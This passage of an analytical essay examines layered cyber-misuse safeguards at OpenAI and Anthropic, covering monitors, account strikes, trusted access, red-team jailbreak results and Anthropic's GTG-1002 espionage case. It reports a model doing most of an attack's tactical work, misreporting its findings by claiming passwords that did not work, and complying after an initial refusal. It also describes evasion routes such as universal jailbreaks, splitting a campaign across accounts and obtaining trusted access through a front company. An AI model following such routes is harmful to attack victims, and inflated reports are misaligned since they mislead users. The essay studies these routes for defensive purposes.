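GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability, one level below Critical. A High model removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of cyber operations, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definite proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed every preliminary test.

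### Campaigns and opportunistic abuse

OpenAI's cyber safeguards are mainly meant to stop sustained campaigns, in which coordinated attackers combine several abilities over a long period and adapt when defenders respond. These attackers often use custom-built tools, and their aims include espionage, disruption and large-scale theft. OpenAI distinguishes such campaigns from opportunistic abuse, which is occasional and simple: phishing, password theft, basic malware, or ransomware aimed at any vulnerable target.

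OpenAI concluded that the worst cyber risks are best judged by the whole operation, because a single action reveals so little. But a model receives requests one at a time, so OpenAI also needed a way to sort them. Its taxonomy has three main categories:

- **Low-risk dual-use requests** have a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly help an attacker.
- **High-risk dual-use requests** involve complex exploitation, scanning on a large scale, AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities, or attack tools used against well-defended systems. They stop short of stealing data, deploying malware or destroying anything.
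- **Harmful actions** are unauthorized or destructive acts against somebody else's systems, such as stealing credentials or running working malware.

Malware and credential theft are also typical of opportunistic abuse, so a taxonomy designed with campaigns in mind covers weaker attackers too. It is less useful for telling authorized activity from unauthorized activity. A penetration tester with the owner's consent may take the same steps against a server as an intruder would, and the wording of a request can't prove that the owner consented.

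### What each layer lets through

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful actions. Dual-use requests fall between these. The system card's overview describes the model as completing them, but the section on training describes it as withholding high-risk information and otherwise answering as helpfully as it can. The difference matters because OpenAI gives logged-in users high-risk capabilities by default, and the other safeguard layers would have little to restrict if the model always withheld high-risk information.

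To test the training, OpenAI measured how often the model followed the policy on prompts from real traffic and on artificial ones. GPT-5.3-Codex followed it more often than GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous programming model, but slightly less often than the general-purpose GPT-5.2-Thinking. In return, it was more helpful with legitimate requests.

The conversation monitor has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a prompt or response is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model called the safety reasoner assigns it to a category in the taxonomy. The monitor should let through everything that is low-risk or unrelated to cybersecurity. When it detects anything riskier, the system can block the content, send the request to a weaker model, add to the account's record or alert investigators.

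OpenAI set the first tier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the safety reasoner on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version. The reasoner caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous responses, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the dangerous categories. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous cases. The rates will differ in ordinary use, because that traffic contains fewer borderline cases and far fewer attacks.

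As with Anthropic's newer classifiers, an attack gets through if either tier misses it. If the tiers missed independently at these rates, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous responses. The actual share could be higher because a request for a complete exploit is easy to recognize as related to cybersecurity.

Account enforcement allows for the occasional suspicious request. OpenAI records strikes against each account, and experts review the serious cases. OpenAI may warn users, restrict their access to advanced cyber capabilities, suspend them, or ban them. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can assign each of their users an identifier, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole company.

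Under trust-based access, anyone who logs in starts with the model's full cyber capabilities. Users who often make high-risk requests must verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep full access. The programme is for work such as penetration testing and reverse-engineering malware. Verified users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission, and OpenAI can remove those who keep trying.

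Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also delayed full API access to the model at launch. The API lets customers' software call the model automatically, so an attacker without full access would have found it harder to run the model on a large scale.

The system card gives no test results for account enforcement or identity checks, such as the share of malicious accounts that reviewers catch or the share of false identities that pass vetting. These two layers matter most against organized groups, so the published numbers cover the safeguards that such groups are best able to avoid.

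### What the red teams found

OpenAI focused mostly on the safety reasoner when it tested the stack against skilled attackers. In one campaign, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which had to work on six sample requests. They found six that worked on all the requests and 14 that worked on at least four. That is an average of about 229 hours per complete jailbreak, though the more skilled teams found theirs faster and the less skilled teams reported none.

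In the other campaign, red-teamers looked for content that the reasoner should have blocked but didn't. They confirmed 132 cases in 2,151 hours, or about one every 16 hours. Both campaigns used earlier models and a monitor that was still changing, so their results are only a rough guide to the released system.

The UK's AI Security Institute took ten hours to develop a universal single-message jailbreak by hand. When testers could try up to 200 times, the jailbreak got prohibited answers to 77.8% of the requests in a set supplied by OpenAI.

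OpenAI judged that these results shouldn't delay the launch. It argued that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, that it could quickly fix any that became public, and that a successful jailbreaker would still face detection and enforcement. The last argument is stronger for a method that needs many tries, because each failure can be recorded against the account. But if the method also hides the dangerous content from the monitor, the successful attempts may not be recorded. Two hundred attempts would also be harder to connect if each came from a different account.

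### Sending requests to a weaker model

With so many false alarms, automatic bans would punish many innocent programmers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, describes a milder response, in which the system reroutes high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyber tasks. A programmer flagged by mistake still gets an answer and can regain access to the stronger model by joining Trusted Access.

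How much protection rerouting provides depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the fallback, GPT-5.2-Thinking, succeeded in 47% of scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex in 80%. But in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex, both at network attacks (100% to 86%) and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (80% to 72%). Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so its results don't prove that GPT-5.2 is the better attacker, but they do suggest that rerouting weakens an attacker less than OpenAI's own scores imply.

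Users can see when OpenAI has rerouted their requests. This is fair to honest customers, who would otherwise wonder why the answers had got worse. Attackers can also see which requests set off the monitor and reword the next one.

At first, the restriction could apply to a whole account. OpenAI planned to switch to checking each request separately in most cases, because some legitimate users wouldn't want to join Trusted Access. With separate checks, a programmer who asks one odd question doesn't have their whole account restricted, but an attacker who triggers the monitor once can also return immediately to the stronger model with a request that looks harmless.

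### Three users

Suppose a novice asks GPT-5.3-Codex for a program that steals passwords from other people's computers. The model should refuse this harmful request. If the novice uses a jailbreak copied from a forum, the monitor may still recognize the malware in the prompt or the response. Account enforcement is a third obstacle if the novice keeps trying, although a single request is unlikely to lead to a ban. Verified access adds little, since the novice is already logged in and no identity check would entitle anyone to this help.

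All four layers can act against a second user, who spends weeks asking for help finding vulnerabilities in well-defended software and turning them into exploits. This user never asks for malware and says they are a researcher. The model may hold back the riskiest details, and the monitor may send the requests to GPT-5.2. Strikes accumulate, and OpenAI eventually demands proof of identity.

But account enforcement and identity checks both depend on the monitor, because OpenAI has to recognize high-risk requests before it can count strikes or notice that somebody makes them often. If a user finds a phrasing that the monitor classifies as low-risk, neither layer is likely to start, and the model's own training becomes the only obstacle.

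An organized group planning to break into a power company could open twenty accounts that look like those of ordinary programmers. It could use one to ask how a network protocol works, another to get help with a scanning script, and a third to have a bug explained. Because every request is low-risk, the model would help, as OpenAI intended, and nothing would trigger the monitor. No account would collect strikes or have to go through verification.

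| User | Safety training | Conversation monitor | Account enforcement | Verified access | Layers that could stop the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice asking for malware | Refuses | Can block the request or the answer | Acts if the novice persists | Adds little | Two at first, then three |
| Persistent user with high-risk requests | May withhold details | Can block or reroute | Strikes accumulate | Demands proof of identity | Four, or one if the monitor is fooled |
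| Organized group with plausible accounts | Helps with each piece | Lets each piece through | Sees little on any one account | Never triggered | One at most, if investigators connect the accounts |

Investigators are the main threat to the group. OpenAI also opens investigations based on threat intelligence, so a tip from another company or a victim could expose accounts that the monitor had not flagged. As in the earlier calculation, the result depends on whether anyone opens a case.

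The group could instead apply for Trusted Access through a front company. It would have to pass the vetting, and the monitor would still check for harmful actions. But verified users are allowed to ask for help finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the group's own experts could carry out the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that bad actors might gain trusted access, that its identity-checking supplier might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new names.

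It also listed the splitting of campaigns into low-risk steps as a remaining danger and called the problem "under-studied". This gap is serious because the greatest danger in OpenAI's threat model comes from long, coordinated operations, while most of its safeguard layers react to something visibly dangerous in a single request or on a single account. Opportunists therefore face more layers than the attackers OpenAI was most worried about.

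### One taxonomy behind every layer

OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model, build the monitor and choose accounts for human review, so these layers share a definition of what is dangerous even though they work very differently.

Suppose the taxonomy misclassifies help with a new attack technique as low-risk dual-use. OpenAI then trains the model to give that help, the safety reasoner allows it, and the account gets no strikes. An expert reviewer might see the danger at once, but the account never reaches one because the taxonomy also determines which accounts experts review. Better training or a more accurate monitor wouldn't prevent this common-mode failure, because each would only apply the wrong classification more reliably.

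The red teams could easily have missed such a mistake. In the second campaign, a prompt or response that the monitor missed counted as a finding only if two expert labellers agreed that it broke OpenAI's cyber policy. The testers were therefore measuring how well the monitor applied the policy, and dangerous help that the policy allowed did not count as a finding. OpenAI revised the policy during this period and may have closed some gaps that way. It also warned that experts can disagree about borderline cases even when they share a taxonomy.

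Sharing one taxonomy is still useful because OpenAI can then measure every layer against the same categories, which it would need to do to fill in a coverage table. When its staff discover a missing technique, one change to the taxonomy can guide the next round of training, the monitor's instructions and the list of accounts to review. Separate definitions could also leave some cases with no team responsible for them, as happened with Honduras at Facebook.

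The argument also extends across companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes work with other developers, through the Frontier Model Forum, towards a consistent understanding of attackers and their methods. A warning from one company could improve everyone's safeguards, and attackers couldn't escape a good policy by changing supplier. But a shared blind spot would spread just as widely, and attackers could exploit the same bad policy at every supplier.

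The common taxonomy looks worth keeping, as long as some efforts to find attackers don't depend on it. An investigator can start from a real break-in and trace which AI requests helped. A red team can try to complete an attack by any means, then report every step the safeguards allowed. OpenAI's 2025 post describes red teams that try to get past all its defences from end to end, "just like a determined and well-resourced adversary might", but the two campaigns in the February system card were much narrower.

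### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

After February, OpenAI gave verified users progressively more freedom. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) stated that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next main model, classifiers blocked verified defenders less often. A smaller, more heavily vetted group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reported that both groups would need phishing-resistant logins from June 2026.

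In August, OpenAI reorganized this access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders the company's general models without the system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests, though the models' own refusals stayed in place. Daybreak Red gave access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which refuse much less.

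OpenAI compared its access levels using requests for advanced help, such as chaining exploits together and getting around login systems. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the guardrails hardly changed the general model's result, so its training was what blocked nearly all of these requests.

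Each tier therefore removes one layer. A criminal who stole a Blue account would still have to jailbreak the model, while one who stole a Red account would seldom need to. OpenAI relies on account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations to guard against misuse of a stolen Red account. It began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts on September 1, 2026. These keys protect strongly against the use of stolen passwords, but they don't stop a dishonest member of an approved team.

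Daybreak Red uses a separate model, which an outsider can't reach by jailbreaking the general one. Daybreak Blue lacks that protection.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical cyber level. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

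The general version of GPT-6 Astra helps with ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* noted that it blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that users without trusted access can't use it for large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents or for building chains of exploits. Logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex started with its full cyber capabilities and had to verify their identity to keep them. For the most dangerous work, users now have to earn access first.

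Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI called alpha testers, would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Blue access raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a vulnerability is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on requests to simulate an attacker. Astra still completes only 3.5% of the more advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber almost always completed.

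OpenAI also made the model harder to jailbreak. With the other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI used earlier models as targets when it generated the attacks. However, half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so familiarity with the prompts doesn't fully explain Astra's higher refusal rate.

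### Changes to monitoring and enforcement

Astra's monitor still has two tiers, and the second still sorts content by the taxonomy. The first tier is stronger because it now includes classifiers that analyze the model's internal activity as well as ones that analyze text. If any of them flags content, that content is sent for closer review. For higher-risk uses, a similar classifier can pause an answer partway through while another check assesses whether it is harmful.

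Refusal training used to set the same boundary for everyone, but OpenAI can now have its model refuse more requests from a persistent attacker than from an ordinary programmer. It trained Astra with an additional, stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use help. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it can switch that account to the stricter boundary and have the monitor consider more context, including earlier conversations. It can still warn, restrict or ban users.

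This approach matches safeguards to attacker classes while keeping them overlapping, since the suspicious user faces stricter refusals in addition to the monitor. It depends on OpenAI putting each account in the right class. The persistent user from the earlier example would soon face the stricter refusals, but the group with twenty plausible accounts would not unless something made those accounts look risky.

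By September, OpenAI had expanded its threat model to explicitly cover people who combine permitted steps across conversations, accounts and products, as well as compromised accounts inside the trusted programmes. The system card describes using more context to monitor suspicious users but gives no figure for how often OpenAI detects a campaign split among accounts that don't look suspicious.

Another monitor checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the model is going beyond what the user asked, and can pause or stop the task. This protects people from a misbehaving agent but adds little against misuse, because a malicious user's agent may be doing exactly what the user asked.

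For biology, OpenAI trained Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that they would fail on different attacks. Separate training can prevent one bad batch of examples from weakening both, but it can't help with a technique that the policy permits. OpenAI doesn't mention training the two separately for cyber.

One improvement to the tests bears on omissions from the taxonomy. OpenAI checked whether jailbreaks helped anyone finish a working exploit on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities in the software that runs code on web pages. A working exploit counts as a success for the attacker however the taxonomy labels each step. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development, and OpenAI put fixes in place. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met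 OpenAI's criteria, although the first criterion was whether the jailbreak produced something the policy forbids.

### GPT-6 Cyber and a wider circle of trusted users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to attack. The model can't confirm that the permission is genuine, but this training can make it less likely to move from an approved system to someone else's.

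*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, describes tighter identity and account checks, extra monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These measures strengthen the safeguard layers that remain after OpenAI relaxes refusals.

Those layers must cover more people than they did in February. Thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that approved partners can also build Blue or Red models into their own products and client work. OpenAI therefore depends partly on how carefully those partners choose and supervise their clients. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency and the national cyber agencies of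 France, Germany and Poland among those with access. NATO alone has used as many as 300 billion tokens in a month. People can read only a tiny fraction of that, so an intruder using a trusted account would have to set off an automated check before anyone looked.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI still restricts them too much, and that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Organized groups are the attackers most able to run such models themselves, so OpenAI's restrictions partly hinder defenders, while the strongest attackers can avoid them by using other models. The complaint is weaker for GPT-6 Cyber, as long as no downloadable model can match it.

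## Anthropic's account investigations: a state-sponsored campaign and 832 banned accounts

An organized group with ordinary-looking accounts can get past refusals and classifiers, so stopping it depends largely on investigators. Anthropic has published three detailed reports on what its investigators found: one on an espionage campaign, one on 832 banned accounts, and one that collects cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The reports are useful evidence of how well a developer can distinguish classes of attacker, but they cover only the attackers Anthropic caught.

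### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

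Human operators chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. The operators also made a few important decisions along the way, such as when to move from reconnaissance to a real attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

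Anthropic's evidence for this autonomy includes the speed of the operation. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second, which nobody could do by hand. That is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't establish the 80 to 90% figure, which is best treated as a rough judgement. The operator's share of the time in the example is only 3 or 4%, while Anthropic puts the human share of the whole campaign at 10 to 20% of "total effort" without explaining how it measured effort.

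The model also exaggerated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. This obstacle is accidental and will probably shrink as models become more reliable.

### Which safeguards the group met

The group got past the model's refusals. Anthropic already had classifiers for cyber misuse, since it says it improved them after the campaign, but in its report it doesn't mention them blocking any of the group's requests, nor does it mention an identity check. The sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether software or a person noticed it first.

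This is roughly what we would expect for an organized group from the coverage table at the start. The layers that check each request as it arrives did little, and the evidence that exposed the group built up over many requests. GTG-1002's high level of activity therefore made it easier to detect. A group that did the same work more slowly might have taken longer to stand out.

### Harm before and after detection

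By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the group had broken into some of its targets. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), adds that the model had prepared tens of thousands of proprietary records for removal from a victim's systems, and that an operator directed the final download.

Some of the harm could also continue without Claude. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to breached networks for longer-term spying. Banning an account doesn't remove intruders from those networks, so a warning from Anthropic was probably more useful to the breached organizations than the ban.

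After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts against its remaining targets, and the warnings gave victims a chance to shut the intruders out.

It's hard to say how much harm this prevented. The group broke into a handful of its 30 targets, but Anthropic didn't necessarily save the rest, because some attacks may already have failed and the group could have continued with another model. Anthropic also didn't publish the date of the group's first request, so outsiders can't work out how long the group operated before detection. That length of time is the most useful single measure of an investigation layer that acts after the fact.

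Outsiders can check little else in the account, because the report names no victims and lists no internet addresses or malware signatures that other defenders could search for in their own records. Anthropic also had an incomplete view, since it could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic's later disclosures are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists addresses and domains for several operations and notes that Microsoft had separately described a method used in one of them.

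The investigation improved other layers. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Meta similarly used its study of Doppelganger to create automatic blocks. In both cases, a later group using the same method should get less far than the first organized group did.

### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

A single campaign can't show how attackers differ from each other, so Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of them and investigators had found others. The sample included only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because their records were detailed enough to analyse.

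The researchers summarized what each account had done, then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour. It lists tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). The researchers recorded 13,873 observations across the accounts, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

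Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the intent is, the person's technical skill, threat intelligence, and efforts to avoid detection |
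| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the product used is |
| Impact | 30 | The actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Guru and colleagues added these parts together. Many risk formulas multiply them, which makes the total zero if any part is zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which is sensible if the aim is to decide which accounts deserve attention. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

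The score also depends on some of the safeguards it is supposed to inform. Anthropic's classifiers supply part of the impact score, and Claude grades each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools. If a classifier doesn't recognize a dangerous technique, it may fail to block the request and also give the account a lower score. Investigators who used the score to choose cases would then be less likely to look at the account, a common-mode failure in which one error weakens both blocking and investigation.

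### Skill, number of techniques and product

The most skilled attackers used only slightly more techniques than the least skilled. The averages were about 20 and 16, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study.

Neither skill nor the number of techniques predicted risk very well. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between an account's number of techniques and its risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the risk score includes points for skill, they removed those points before comparing it with skill, and found a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation in scores.

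The correlation may look weak partly because of how Anthropic measured skill. If the model does the difficult work, an expert and a beginner can both type short, simple instructions, which give Claude little evidence to tell them apart. Random errors in the grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is, so the study doesn't prove that skill has stopped mattering. But a developer trying to sort accounts faces the same problem, because it has the same prompts to go on.

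The product an attacker used was also a poor guide to risk. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so its use does little to identify the dangerous ones. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk levels. This is a little surprising, because the formula gives the API and Claude Code extra points for their potential to automate an attack. The other parts of the score must have varied enough to hide that difference.

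GTG-1002 shows that these signals can be misleading. It received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, so an investigator who sorted accounts by number of techniques would have had no reason to open GTG-1002's case first.

### When the developer can't tell who is attacking

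A coverage table sorts people into classes, but a developer sees only accounts and requests. If safeguards differ by class, a person or system must first decide which class each account belongs to. Mistakes at this step can make good safeguards later in the stack ineffective.

For example, if a developer mistakes an organized group for a collection of casual users, investigators don't look at it. The result is much the same as when nobody opens a case in the earlier calculation, whether or not the stack is nested.

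The developer could respond by investigating more accounts, but organized groups are so rare that finding them would take a lot of work. As an invented example, suppose organized groups hold 1% of misused accounts, and a fairly good test flags 90% of their accounts and 10% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to organized groups, so investigators would have to examine about 12 flagged accounts to find one that did. If the test flagged 20% of the other accounts, they would have to examine about 23.

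Skill has become a less reliable way to classify attackers as AI does more of the work. According to CyberScoop's summary of the September 2026 report, AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. In one case Anthropic describes, a single French-speaking activist did what looks like the work of a team, attacking 42 political parties, media organizations and related bodies and getting inside at least 14. In another, a Chinese espionage operation included two undergraduates, whom a developer might dismiss as students.

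Anthropic now thinks criminals and state groups differ more in intent than in sophistication. That is probably right, but it doesn't help much with sorting attackers, because a dual-use request doesn't reveal the sender's intent.

The classes are still useful for deciding how much protection is needed. A state that steals military secrets can do a different kind of damage than a criminal who steals card numbers, even if both use the same tools. A developer can plan for both even though it often won't know which one is behind an account.

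### Stage of attack and degree of automation

An attacker's requests to the model still help indicate the attacker's level of risk. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no single technique that was a better marker of high risk. Several other methods used inside a breached network, such as extracting stored login details, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole sample.

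But lateral movement is a limited warning sign. The averages differ by less than ten points on a 100-point scale, so many accounts that used it must score no higher than many that didn't. Only 6.5% of accounts used it. It also appears late, because an attacker who asks for help moving through a network has usually already broken in.

The signal may also be weakening. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Malware development and similar preparation fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. But if the changes continue, more low-risk attackers will use the methods that now distinguish dangerous ones.

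Anthropic expects the degree of automation to remain useful for longer. GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffolding, the software around the model that let it carry out one stage after another with little human input. Automation leaves traces that a developer can look for, such as very fast requests, attack tools connected to the model, and long chains of actions between human instructions. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to detect these patterns because MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for them.

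Automation alone doesn't prove misuse, since penetration testers also automate their attacks, and programmers leave agents working for hours on harmless projects. A useful alarm would have to combine signs of automation with evidence about the target or type of activity.

Automation is also not a lasting sign of which class an attacker belongs to. Three months after the study appeared, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can download software that reproduces much of the scaffolding. A highly automated attack is still more worrying than a conversation about malware, because it can hit more victims faster, but it no longer suggests that a state is responsible.

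These findings favour safeguards that respond to what an account does over safeguards that first guess who owns it. Anthropic now blocks prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models as requests arrive. Riskier dual-use work goes through a verification programme for defenders. OpenAI's strikes also depend on an account's conduct. These measures can all act without establishing whether an attacker is a spy or a student, but they must still recognize harmful activity that the attacker has disguised.

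### The attackers missing from the data

The share of accounts in the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more dangerous operations, but acknowledges that better detection may also have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could account for a lot of the change. Suppose the mix of attackers stayed the same all year. For the share of riskier accounts among those banned to rise from 33% to 56%, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5. An improvement that large is possible for a company that was expanding its classifiers and investigations after a major espionage case. The cause is probably a mixture of better detection and more dangerous attackers, but the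 proportions can't be determined from the data.

The cut-off between low and medium risk could also exaggerate the trend. If many accounts scored close to it, a small rise in their scores would move many of them into the higher category. The written study doesn't give the average score for each half of the year, which would help show whether this happened.

Anthropic detected all 832 accounts in the sample. The data therefore excludes any group that never raised suspicion, however dangerous, and can't provide a miss rate for any safeguard layer.

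The selection probably also distorts the comparison between classes. Careful groups are harder to find, so the skilled attackers in the sample may be the careless ones. If the missing groups behave differently, signals that work on the sample may fail against them. For example, lateral movement might be the best marker among banned accounts because attackers who ask Claude for help with it are easier to catch, while careful groups do it themselves.

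Choosing accounts with detailed records adds another bias. An attacker whom Anthropic banned after two crude requests would leave too little to analyse, and a group that used Claude only for a few small tasks might too. The study may therefore leave out many of the least and most cautious attackers. Its typical figure of 16 techniques per account describes people who used Claude enough to leave a substantial record, and may not be typical of all misuse.

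Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts it caught were detected by automated safeguards and how many by investigators. A breakdown of those numbers by risk level would show whether automated systems mostly catch weaker attackers and investigators mostly catch stronger ones, which is the assumption behind assigning different layers to different classes of attacker.

### Which layer caught which attacker

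The September 2026 report partly fills this gap. Anthropic released it on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Many of the report's cases include a short description of how Anthropic found the activity or what its safeguards did. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent ordinary misuse.

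| Type of misuse | How Anthropic found the cases | What refusals and classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Nine influence operations | Outside tips for two, internal detections for two, its own investigations for five | Refused some requests, after which the users often reworded them |
| Six weapons and procurement cases | Its own investigations for at least four | Blocked many requests from one group, but not all |
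| Five biology cases | A classifier's block started one investigation; the report is less specific about the rest | Blocked the riskiest work on stronger models and allowed much of the rest |
| Cyber and surveillance operations | Mostly not stated | Refused many openly harmful requests, but less reliably when users split up the work |

Human investigators found more than half of the influence operations, which supports using people against organized campaigns. One of the two tips came from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, and led to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI sent the other after seeing a banned user return to its service, and that tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

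Those tips are also limited evidence about what Anthropic misses. In both cases its review began with outside information, so its own systems had either not detected the activity or not given it priority. Two cases out of nine are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and Anthropic might have found both eventually.

The label "internal investigations" is also vague, because an investigation can begin when a classifier flags a conversation, when an analyst follows up on an old case, or when an account resembles one Anthropic has already banned. Crediting the investigator alone would sometimes hide the contribution of an automated layer.

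The first biology case shows how two layers can work together. In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every related exchange, but investigators continued because the subject and the military institute involved worried them. They discovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Blocking the requests would not have revealed the platform on its own.

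In the second biology case, the classifiers limited the harm without exposing the user. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. As with OpenAI's rerouting, the benefit depends on how much weaker the models still available to the user are.

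The other three biology cases involved work on immune evasion in one family of viruses and on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The classifiers let most of it through by design, because they target known biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the researchers meant harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that the most capable biology models should be available only through trusted access.

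Claude did not refuse harmful requests consistently. It refused one Iranian user's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the safeguards did worse when the same user split the work into smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to help with a report on people the authorities considered troublesome, then complied after further prompting. Another account in that case used Claude across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had performed inconsistently and said it was using the cases to improve them.

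### One account is not one attacker

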